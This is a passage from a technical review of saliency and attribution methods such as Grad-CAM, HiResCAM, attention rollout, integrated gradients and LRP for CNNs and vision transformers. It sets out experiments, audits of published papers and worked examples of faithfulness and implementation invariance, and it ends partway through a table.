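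Before training, each feature map's weight is as likely to be positive as negative, and so is the weighted sum in any cell where some filter is active. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the expected value is positive. About half of all random initialisations would still leave a given cell blank, so the theorem does not imply that every map is wrong in every cell. The theorem applies only before training.

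To test whether the problem persists after training, Taimeskhanov's team modified VGG-16. They removed the last pooling step, which left a 14 × 14 grid, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of this grid to the first fully connected layer. Each cell in the top five rows still depends on a large area of the image, including pixels well below the cell's own position. Allowing for this, the team found that the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The masked network was still a reasonable classifier. Its first choice was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet test images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

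The team then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another showing the same kind of animal. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, then cropped the result so that one animal lay mostly in the unseen zone. The network could recognise only the upper animal, so a faithful map should not highlight the lower rows.

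| Method | Unseen-zone score, STACK-MIX | Unseen-zone score, STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The score is a ratio of norms. To compute it, the team squared every value in the enlarged heat map, added up the squares in the unseen zone and took the square root, then divided by the same quantity for the whole map. For a single image, a score of 22.7% means that the unseen zone holds about 5% of the squared heat (0.227² is about 0.05), not 22.7% of the heat. A map with the same heat everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, because the zone covers 24% of the map. Grad-CAM puts much less heat in the zone than a uniform map would, but it should put none there.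 Its score varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. They compute their weights without gradients but still give each feature map one weight for all its cells. A feature map that responds to fur in both animals gets a high weight because of the upper animal, so the saliency map also highlights the lower one. EigenCAM shows the main pattern in the activations, which does not depend on the class being explained. This explains why it did no better than a uniform map.

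HiResCAM scored zero because the gradient is zero wherever the activations have no path to the output. This explanation doesn't depend on the proof for a single fully connected layer, and the masked network has three.

### The cost of HiResCAM

In this experiment, HiResCAM left 61% of each image blank, although only 24% could not affect the network's output. The bottom nine rows of the grid have zero gradient, so the enlarged map is zero from pixel row 89 down. The pixels in rows 89 to 170 can still influence the output through the grid cells above them. These rows make up about 37% of the image, and HiResCAM can never highlight them.

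If the network's final layers meet the proof's conditions, an auditor can rely on HiResCAM to identify which cells of the last grid added to the score. The proof does not extend to individual pixels. A cell's value may depend on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers in the heat map, so the pixels under a cold cell may still have affected the score. Grad-CAM maps have the same limitation in addition to the averaging problem.

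A network with most of its grid disconnected is also an extreme case. Shahbodaghkhan's team compared the methods on ordinary classifiers. On 180 brain scans, the mean area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.465 for Grad-CAM and 0.442 for HiResCAM. On 180 photographs, it was 0.361 and 0.341. HiResCAM also had the better insertion score on both sets, by a similar margin. These gains are consistent but small, so the averaging problem may have only a modest effect on many everyday maps. However, an auditor can't tell from a single map whether it is badly affected.

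### Randomization checks

Grad-CAM had earlier passed a well-known set of tests from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper argued that a map can help debug a model only if it depends on what the model has learned. An edge detector uses no model, yet it can produce pictures that look much like saliency maps.

In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For Inception v3, an image classifier, they did this in 17 stages. After each stage they compared the new map with the original. A map that hardly changes cannot depend much on the learned weights.

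The second test compared the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a new network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The new network was trained until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than chance on new images.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. This also weakens the human studies in the original Grad-CAM paper, because those studies used Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear on structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look. By that score, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

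Grad-CAM can pass these tests and still mark unused regions because the tests check only whether the map changes with the weights. In a layer with many feature maps, randomizing the weights changes the proportions in which Grad-CAM combines the maps, so the heat map changes. But Grad-CAM still applies one weight to all the cells of each feature map. In the two-cell example, moving the linear layer's weight of 1 from the top-left cell to the bottom-right cell makes the network use a different part of the image, but the average gradient is still 0.25, so Grad-CAM's map does not change. A randomization test cannot isolate this error because it also changes the averages.

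Inception v3, the most realistic network in the 2018 study, also ends in global average pooling. Averaging the gradients at its last layer therefore loses nothing, so the problem could not have appeared there.

### Criticism of the checks and later tests

The result of a randomization check depends partly on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it. A good method would then give similar maps for both networks. They built tasks in which the correct answer depends on only one of two objects, such as a digit with a shape beside it. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks and highlighted the right object. They agree that a useful method must depend on the model, but suggest that this requirement may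 be too weak to distinguish existing methods. They did not test Grad-CAM.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did better than the input gradient on this test, but randomization checks ranked them the other way. The paper gives two reasons for the conflict. First, a method that produced unrelated random dots each time would get an excellent score on the randomization checks, because no two of its maps would be alike. Second, randomizing the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should not highlight the grass before or after randomization. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserved so much information that the logits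 before and after randomizing a layer remained correlated.

Researchers still use these checks. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a plant disease classifier, reports that Grad-CAM's maps became almost uniform after the last part of the network was randomized. This shows that the maps depended on the trained weights, but not that they marked the parts of the leaf that the classifier used.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the check on a wider range of methods, using 60 brain scans and five random draws. They randomized only the classifier's final part and measured the absolute rank correlation between the old and new maps. It was 0.27 for HiResCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.68 for Grad-CAM++, 0.92 for LayerCAM and 1.00 for EigenCAM. LayerCAM and EigenCAM gave nearly the same maps as before, even though the network could no longer classify anything. When the team randomized more layers, the results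 varied too much between draws to rank the gradient-based methods.

LayerCAM's result shows that sensitivity to the weights and correct location are separate properties. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the positive part of the gradient in the same cell, so, like HiResCAM, it would mark nothing in the bottom nine rows of the masked VGG network's grid. Yet its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, while Grad-CAM's maps changed a lot but marked the unseen zone. An auditor would need both a randomization test and a masking test to catch both faults.

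A planted clue tests location more directly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* describes a classifier trained on images with a marker in a 5 × 5 pixel corner. It was right on 98% of marked test images but 63% of clean ones. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell in the corner on every marked image and on 92% of clean ones, while the input gradient's fell there on 56% of clean ones. The textbook interprets the result on clean images as a sign that the model still relies on the corner. The heat could also be misplaced, since clean images have no marker. Changing the corner's pixels in the clean images and measuring how much the output changes would help distinguish these explanations.

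## What happens when Grad-CAM is applied to a transformer?

Grad-CAM gives each channel of a layer one weight by averaging gradients over that channel's grid of values, called a feature map. Transformer layers don't come with these grids as convolutional layers do, so anyone who runs Grad-CAM on a vision transformer must choose which internal values to use as feature maps. Researchers have made this choice in many ways, and the resulting heat maps can differ completely. Most authors don't report which choice they made.

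### Inside a transformer block

A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. It converts each patch into a token, which is a list of 768 numbers, and adds a code for the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks in sequence.

Each block starts by rescaling the numbers in every token, a step called normalization. Next, in the attention step, it calculates a weight for every pair of tokens. The first token takes in a transformed copy of the second, called its value, in proportion to that weight. The weights form a 197 × 197 matrix in which each row adds up to 1. Each block of ViT-B/16 has 12 of these attention units, called heads, which run in parallel, each with its own matrix.

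The block adds the combined result to the tokens it started with and normalizes them again. It then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network and adds the output. The running total carried from block to block is called the residual stream. After the last block, a linear layer computes the logits from the class token, without using the 196 patch tokens.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang et al., 2026) lists six sets of numbers in each block that could be used in place of the feature maps.

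| Stand-in for the feature maps | Size in ViT-B/16 | What the heat map then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the first normalization | 197 × 768 | Which patches hold features that matter to the score, before this block mixes them |
| Attention matrix | 197 × 197 for each head | How strongly one token, usually the class token, draws on each patch |
| Head outputs | 197 × 64 for each head | What each position holds after taking in values from other positions |
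| Tokens after the second normalization | 197 × 768 | The same mixture from all heads, added to the earlier tokens |
| Feed-forward output | 197 × 768 | What the feed-forward network adds at each position |
| Residual stream after the block | 197 × 768 | Everything that has built up at each position so far |

Using the tokens from the first normalization stays closest to ordinary Grad-CAM, and the popular software library pytorch-grad-cam works this way.

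Attention can move content from any patch to any other in a single step. After several blocks, much of the content in the top-left patch's token may come from elsewhere in the image. The token keeps its place in the list, so the heat map still displays it at the top left. CNNs have a milder form of this problem because the area a cell depends on grows gradually with each layer.

### From tokens to a heat map

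To get a picture, the user discards the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, in patch order. Each of the 768 numbers in a token then counts as one channel. Users who start from an attention matrix instead usually take the row containing the class token's attention weights for the patches and treat each head as a channel.

The gradients need pooling too, and there are two common ways to do it. Write F(i,k) for number k of token i. The user can average over the patches, as in a CNN:

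α_k = (1/196) Σ_i ∂z_c/∂F(i,k), with the sum over patch tokens only

or take the gradient at the class token alone:

α_k = ∂z_c/∂F(class,k)

Whether the weight α_k comes from the gradient averaged over the patches or from the class-token gradient, the heat at patch i is ReLU( Σ_k α_k F(i,k) ). The patch average measures how the logit would respond if channel k rose slightly in every patch, while the class-token gradient measures the response to a slight rise in the class token. Applying the class-token weight to the patches therefore assumes that a channel means the same thing in both places.

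With several heads, the user must also decide whether to add their scores before or after applying ReLU. If one head gives a patch a score of 3 and another gives it −2, adding first produces 1, while applying ReLU first produces 3.

Users must also choose which score to differentiate. Wall and colleagues describe CLIP-ES, a method for outlining objects with CLIP that uses the softmax probability instead of the logit. The gradient of that probability is p_c × (∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k), where k runs over all classes. This avoids the problem of a function added equally to every logit, because its gradient cancels out.

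Some choices of layer produce a blank map. After attention in the last block, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token, so every derivative of the logit with respect to them is zero. Averaging those derivatives gives each channel a weight of zero. This applies to the last block's head outputs, second normalization, feed-forward output and residual stream. The derivatives can still be nonzero at the first normalization in that block, because it comes before the class token attends to the patches. Someone who follows the usual advice for CNNs and picks "the last layer" may get a usable map or an empty one, depending on the point chosen inside the block.

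### A worked example

Suppose the last block has one attention head and four patches, and each patch's value is a single number. The "cat" logit is the sum of the four values, each weighted by the class token's attention to that patch.

| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Grad-CAM on the values | Attention × gradient | Grad-CAM on patch tokens after attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
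| Top right | 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, with the top right and bottom left patches contributing 1 each. A map of the attention weights alone would highlight top left most strongly, even though it contributed nothing. If Grad-CAM is applied to the values, the gradient for each patch is its attention weight. Grad-CAM averages these weights to 0.25 and multiplies every value by that average, so bottom left looks twice as important as top right. The same averaging problem affects CNNs with fully connected layers.

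Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient gives the right answer here, because the derivative of the logit with respect to an attention weight is the patch's value. A real transformer has many blocks, and this product covers only one.

Wall's team ran the different versions on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle blocks were often more convincing than those from the last block. Twelve blocks, six places in each and two ways of pooling the gradient give 144 combinations, before counting the ways to combine heads. Wall and colleagues warn that authors could pick the most convincing map, on purpose or not, and that readers could not tell. A company could select the heat maps it submits to an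 auditor in the same way.

### An audit of 175 papers

To see how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those from the CVF and NeurIPS conference archives and the journal IEEE Access, which left about 550. They read these and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer. They sorted the 175 by the support each paper gave for its version of the method.

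| Support for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only Grad-CAM or relatives designed for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies its adaptation or names an earlier one that it follows | 26 | 15% |
| Cites work on transformers without stating that it used that method | 18 | 10% |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| Cites no earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

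The audit does not report separately how many of the 175 papers specified the layer, the gradient target and the reshaping. The closest figures are for the 26 papers in the second row, of which 13 described a distinct method in enough detail to analyse and the other 13 adopted one of those methods.

Wall and colleagues report gaps in the descriptions of even the 13 distinct methods. Five don't identify exactly which numbers inside the network are used, and three are unclear about the class token. Five leave out some of the averaging over heads or tokens, and two are vague about which score is differentiated.

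The 13 methods also differ in how they use gradients. One method for video averages them over all positions in space and time, much as ordinary Grad-CAM does. Another, used to help design attacks on transformers, multiplies each feature by its own gradient and sums over the channels, as HiResCAM does. Several attention-based versions also skip the averaging. Only some of the methods called "Grad-CAM" therefore have the averaging problem.

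A third method, for classifying lung nodules in medical scans, averages the gradient over the numbers within each token, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel. The published formula then sums the weighted tokens over all patches. This leaves one number per channel rather than one per patch, so producing an image of the scan requires a further step. Wall's team note that the paper doesn't explain how the weighted tokens were turned into the heat map.

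The audit measures what authors wrote, and their code may have been more precise. Citing pytorch-grad-cam, for example, narrows the options but doesn't by itself identify the block. The audit also left out many journals and conferences and did not test whether any maps were faithful. In 135 of the papers, the heat maps were only illustrations. Another 23 papers used the maps as a working part of a larger system, and 17 used them for measurement or evaluation, where an unreported choice could change the results.

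The audit therefore gives good evidence that readers often cannot reproduce a published Grad-CAM map of a transformer, but not that the maps are wrong. An auditor who runs Grad-CAM can avoid the reporting problem by recording each choice, but would need an experiment to find out which choice gives a faithful map.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020, uses the attention matrices and no gradients. For block l, it averages the matrices of all the heads to get A_l. It then mixes this average with the identity matrix I, to allow for the part of each token that skips attention and passes through unchanged:

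Â_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

The method multiplies these matrices together block by block, starting from R_0 = I:

R_l = Â_l R_(l−1)

The class token's row in the final matrix has one weight per patch, and these weights form the heat map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on CNNs and transformers, describes the process as a Markov chain, in which each row gives the probabilities of moving from one token to the others.

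A network with two blocks shows why the multiplication matters. In the first block, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, and every other token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 1. The second block's attention alone would give all the credit to patch 1. Rollout leaves 0.5 with the class token and gives 0.25 to each patch, because half of patch 1's content comes from patch 2.

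Rollout produces the same map whichever class the user asks about, so it cannot separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog". It also leaves out the values, so in the earlier example with four patches it would still rank the top-left patch highest, although that patch added nothing to the logit. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the unchanged part, but the real proportions vary from token to token.

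### The wafer-map study

Jia, Zhao and Li compared rollout with Grad-CAM in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, mainly on wafer maps, which are images showing which chips on a silicon wafer failed testing. A classifier assigns each map to one of eight defect patterns, such as a ring or a scratch, or to a class for maps with no pattern. They used a public collection of 172,950 labelled maps, resized to 64 × 64 pixels, and trained four kinds of network three times each from different random starting points.

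ResNet18 (with an added attention module called CBAM) and DenseNet121 are CNNs. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer with a class token. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and gradually merges neighbouring tokens, so it ends with a grid like a CNN's. Jia and colleagues gave each network the explanation method they judged most natural for it and tested the maps on 198 images per trained network. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero, the background value in a wafer map.

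| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 79.9% | 0.211 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 82.2% | 0.432 | 0.480 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.495 | 0.534 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 90.1% | 0.525 | 0.511 |

ViT-Tiny had the most faithful maps despite having the lowest balanced accuracy, a measure that gives every class equal weight. The four networks' deletion scores fell in the same order for all three random starts, and ViT-Tiny did best on eight of the nine classes. Its weaker accuracy doesn't explain the result, because the order stayed the same on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly.

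The team then repeated the test on one trained copy of each network, with a random order of pixels, with maps from the query-only method RISE, and with blurring instead of blanking.

| Network and its own method | Own map, blanked | Random order, blanked | RISE map, blanked | Own map, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
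| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM did little better than chance on Swin-Tiny and ResNet18, and worse than chance on DenseNet121. The ResNet18 heat maps had almost the same hot area in the upper left for all nine classes. Grad-CAM did poorly even on ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which are CNNs, where it is supposed to work.

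Grid size probably explains much of this. Swin-Tiny's last stage has only a 2 × 2 grid for images this small, and the standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink an image by the same factor. A 2 × 2 map can do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer. ViT-Tiny's patches are 4 × 4 pixels, so rollout had a 16 × 16 grid.

Jia and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, using the last encoder layer, to separate the effect of the method from that of the patch grid. Its deletion score was 0.492, close to the 0.480 for random order. They concluded that rollout's advantage came from reading the attention matrices and not from the small patches. However, the paper's example Grad-CAM map for this network is blank. This would happen if they used the output of the last block, where the patch tokens have no effect on the logit. A blank map ranks the pixels arbitrarily, so a score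 near chance would not show how well Grad-CAM works at a better point in the network. Using the tokens after the first normalization would have been a fairer test.

Comparing two attention maps that use the same patches avoids this difficulty. The class token's attention in the last block alone scored 0.367, averaged over the three trained copies. Full rollout lowered this to 0.211, so combining the blocks clearly helped on this test.

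RISE did better than every network's own method, and its four scores were similar. The networks therefore did depend on particular pixels that Grad-CAM failed to find. RISE ran the network 4,000 times for each image, whereas rollout runs it once.

Blurring reversed much of the ranking. ResNet18's maps did best, and the two transformers' maps did worst. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect leaves traces of it, so a map that picks out the defect precisely gets little credit. They consider blanking the better test for wafer maps because zero already means "no chip here". That argument is reasonable for this kind of image, but the main result still depends on the choice of filler.

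### A second dataset

The results changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects. Jia and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further to tell good items from defective ones. They tested one copy of each network on 200 photographs of defective items, again by blanking pixels.

| Network and its own method | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, RISE |
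|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.792 |

Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks that keep a spatial grid, and finer RISE masks did not reverse this. Rollout lost to RISE on ViT-Tiny, but its maps overlapped best with the defects that people had marked.

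With DenseNet121 and RISE, the average probability of "defective" was about 0.94 both when the team removed pixels and when it restored them. The classifier seems to have given the same answer however much of the photograph remained, perhaps because missing pixels themselves look like a defect. The comparison also used only one trained copy of each network. The results show that rollout's success on wafer maps doesn't automatically carry over to photographs, but they don't establish that Grad-CAM is the better method there.

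### Why Swin accepts Grad-CAM

Swin-Tiny behaved like the CNNs on the photographs, so Jia and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM depends on a spatial grid and not on convolution. The wafer results support this only weakly, since Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny did barely better than random order there.

Swin averages its last grid and passes the average to a linear classification layer, as CAM requires. Applying Grad-CAM to the grid after the last normalization therefore produces a map as exact as on a CNN built for CAM, regardless of how the network produced the grid. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which adds verbal descriptions to heat maps, uses CAM methods on the last stage of both ResNet-50 and Swin.

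The same reasoning applies to some plain vision transformers. Wall and colleagues note that many have no class token, and some of these average their patch tokens instead. For these models, the map is also exact under the same conditions. It is doubtful whether each token still represents its own patch after 12 rounds of attention across the whole image. Swin limits attention to nearby tokens at each step, so its cells should keep a closer connection to their part of the image.

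### Methods rebuilt for transformers

Defenders of methods that use internal access can reply that researchers have designed new ones for transformers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) starts from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on back to the input, while keeping the total constant.

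Attention makes relevance hard to divide because its output is the product of an attention weight and a value, both of which depend on the input, so a rule must split the relevance between them. The skip connections around each attention step also need a rule. Chefer and colleagues derived rules that preserve the total relevance through both. They combined the relevance of each attention weight with its gradient for the chosen class, then multiplied the results across blocks, as rollout does. Unlike rollout, their method gives different maps for different classes. In their tests on image and text transformers, it clearly outperformed the earlier methods.

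One of those earlier methods was Grad-CAM, which Chefer and colleagues had to adapt themselves. Because the final patch tokens have no gradient, they used the class token in the last attention layer, which they described as the best way they had found. Wall and colleagues point out that a method that outperforms this version may not outperform every form of Grad-CAM on a transformer.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists several later variations that add class gradients to attention. Grad-SAM uses the gradients to weight the attention maps, and gradient attention rollout includes them at every step of the multiplication. GMAR uses gradients to weight each head before the rollout begins. *Does Explainability Transfer?* includes AttnLRP, another set of LRP rules for transformers, because the standard rules often fail on them.

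More designs followed in 2026, including *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) in April and *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) in July. Between those two papers, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, proposed a method that steers the gradient's direction to cover important regions more fully. They also changed the class that a transformer assigned to an image by making barely visible changes to the image.

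*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods on CLIP's large vision transformer, including Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method built for CLIP and published in 2024. The best methods used no gradients or activations. They divided the image into 64 regions and searched for the order of regions that restored the model's score fastest. On images that CLIP had classified correctly, a plain step-by-step search reached an insertion score of 0.843 and the paper's improved version reached 0.868, both well ahead of Grad-ECLIP and RISE.

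The search has an advantage in this test because it chooses regions by almost the same quantity that the insertion score measures. It is also slow. Gu and colleagues needed about 4,000 runs per image for the plain version on two CNNs. Still, the result shows that designing a method around a transformer's internals doesn't guarantee the best faithfulness score.

### Whether new methods answer the objection

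The transformer methods show that gradients and activations can be useful for explaining transformers. If anything, they also support the charge in *LEMON* that methods such as Grad-CAM are tied to specific architectures. Rollout requires a class token and attention across the whole image, so Jia and colleagues could not use it on Swin, even though Swin is a transformer. According to Eshghi and colleagues, a later version of Chefer's method was needed for models with separate encoders and decoders or with attention between two kinds of input.

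However, the restriction applies to families of networks rather than individual models, so one set of rules covers every transformer with the same kinds of layers, whatever its size or training data. The restriction does not apply to the input gradient at all. An auditor who has a model's weights can therefore usually find a suitable method, but should test it on that model and the kind of image being audited, because rollout, for example, succeeded on wafers but failed on photographs of objects.

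Comparisons between architectures are harder to make reliable. Rollout gave ViT-Tiny a score of 0.221 and Grad-CAM gave DenseNet121 0.544, but most of that gap came from the explanation methods, since RISE gave the same networks 0.093 and 0.130. The first pair of scores alone could wrongly suggest that the transformer relied on a few clear pixels and the CNN did not. An auditor who wants to compare a CNN with a transformer needs a method that runs unchanged on both, such as RISE or the input gradient.

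## Can two networks with identical behaviour get different maps?

Two networks can give the same output for every possible image and still get different Grad-CAM maps. An auditor who compares the maps may therefore see a difference between networks that behave identically. This also means that nobody can work out a network's Grad-CAM map from its outputs alone, however many queries they send.

### Implementation invariance

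Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. They propose that an attribution method must give such networks identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the parts of the input, and that this definition doesn't involve the network's internal structure.

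They also point out that a network may have more parameters than it needs, so two different sets of weights can compute the same function. Training can end at either set, depending on the random starting point, and they argue that an explanation should not depend on which one it reaches. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that if attributions could differ between networks that compute the same function, they might carry information about the architecture.

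The input gradient meets the requirement because of how mathematicians define a derivative. For a network F and one pixel value x_i:

∂F/∂x_i = the limit of [F(x with x_i raised by h) − F(x)] / h as h shrinks to zero

The derivative of a network's output with respect to its input depends only on the outputs, so two networks with equal outputs for every input have equal derivatives. Software computes the derivative by working back through the layers, but by the chain rule the result is the same for both networks even if their layers differ.

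### Integrated gradients

The input gradient also fails Sundararajan's sensitivity requirement. If an input differs from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, in only one feature and produces a different output, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

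This is the saturation problem again, and it occurs in real classifiers. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan computed gradients for a photograph of a reflex camera. Most of the highlighted pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blanked those areas, the score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

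IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

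Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because its formula uses only gradients of F. Sundararajan's team claimed that it was the only method of its kind to meet all their requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved corrected versions of the claim. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these results all still fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients is free of assumptions.

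### LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works back one layer at a time, so its result can depend on how the network divides up the calculation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. One common rule splits the score equally between two factors.

If the network multiplies 2 by 3 and then the result by 4, the last input gets an attribution of 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the function is the same, but the first input gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

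DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, and passes credit back in proportion to the differences. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks on which it fails:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

When x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. When x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. They are therefore equivalent. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1, and a baseline of (0, 0) leads to these attributions:

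| Method and network | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, g | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, g | 2 | −1 |

In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the credit it passes back. In g, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and the output also rises by 1, so DeepLIFT passes the credit back in full.

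You et al. found the same problem in AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. They built two simplified attention networks that had the same weights and differed only in the order of a matrix multiplication, then tested them on handwritten digits. The correlation between the two networks' maps was 1.0 for integrated gradients but only 0.79 for AttnLRP.

Passing this test doesn't make a method faithful. You and colleagues also removed one pixel at a time and measured the change in the output. The integrated-gradients scores had a correlation of −0.37 with these changes. On sentences classified by the language model BERT, AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the effect of removing words, compared with −0.05 for integrated gradients. Implementation invariance alone is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to choose integrated gradients over AttnLRP.

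The baseline can also change the map. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues took a network that read pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a copy that read the same images on a scale from −1 to 0, adjusting the copy's constants so that its predictions stayed the same. The two networks had the same input gradients, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps.

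For example, if the first network outputs the value of its only pixel, 0.8, that pixel's attribution with a zero baseline is 0.8. The copy receives the pixel as −0.2 and adds 1, so it also outputs 0.8, but the pixel's attribution with a zero baseline is now −0.2. If the baseline is black instead, which is 0 for the first network and −1 for the copy, both attributions are 0.8. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case because the two networks take different numbers as input.

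### Adding a constant to every class

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, showed that CAM is not implementation invariant. In CAM, each class's logit is the average of its map. Adding the same constant to every cell of every class's map raises all the logits equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The displayed map can still change. The original CAM sets negative cells to zero and divides the rest by the maximum. The worked example for Grad-CAM had cell values of 4, 0, 0 and −2 before ReLU, and adding 2 to each has this effect:

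| Cell | Original value | Displayed value | Value plus 2 | Displayed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
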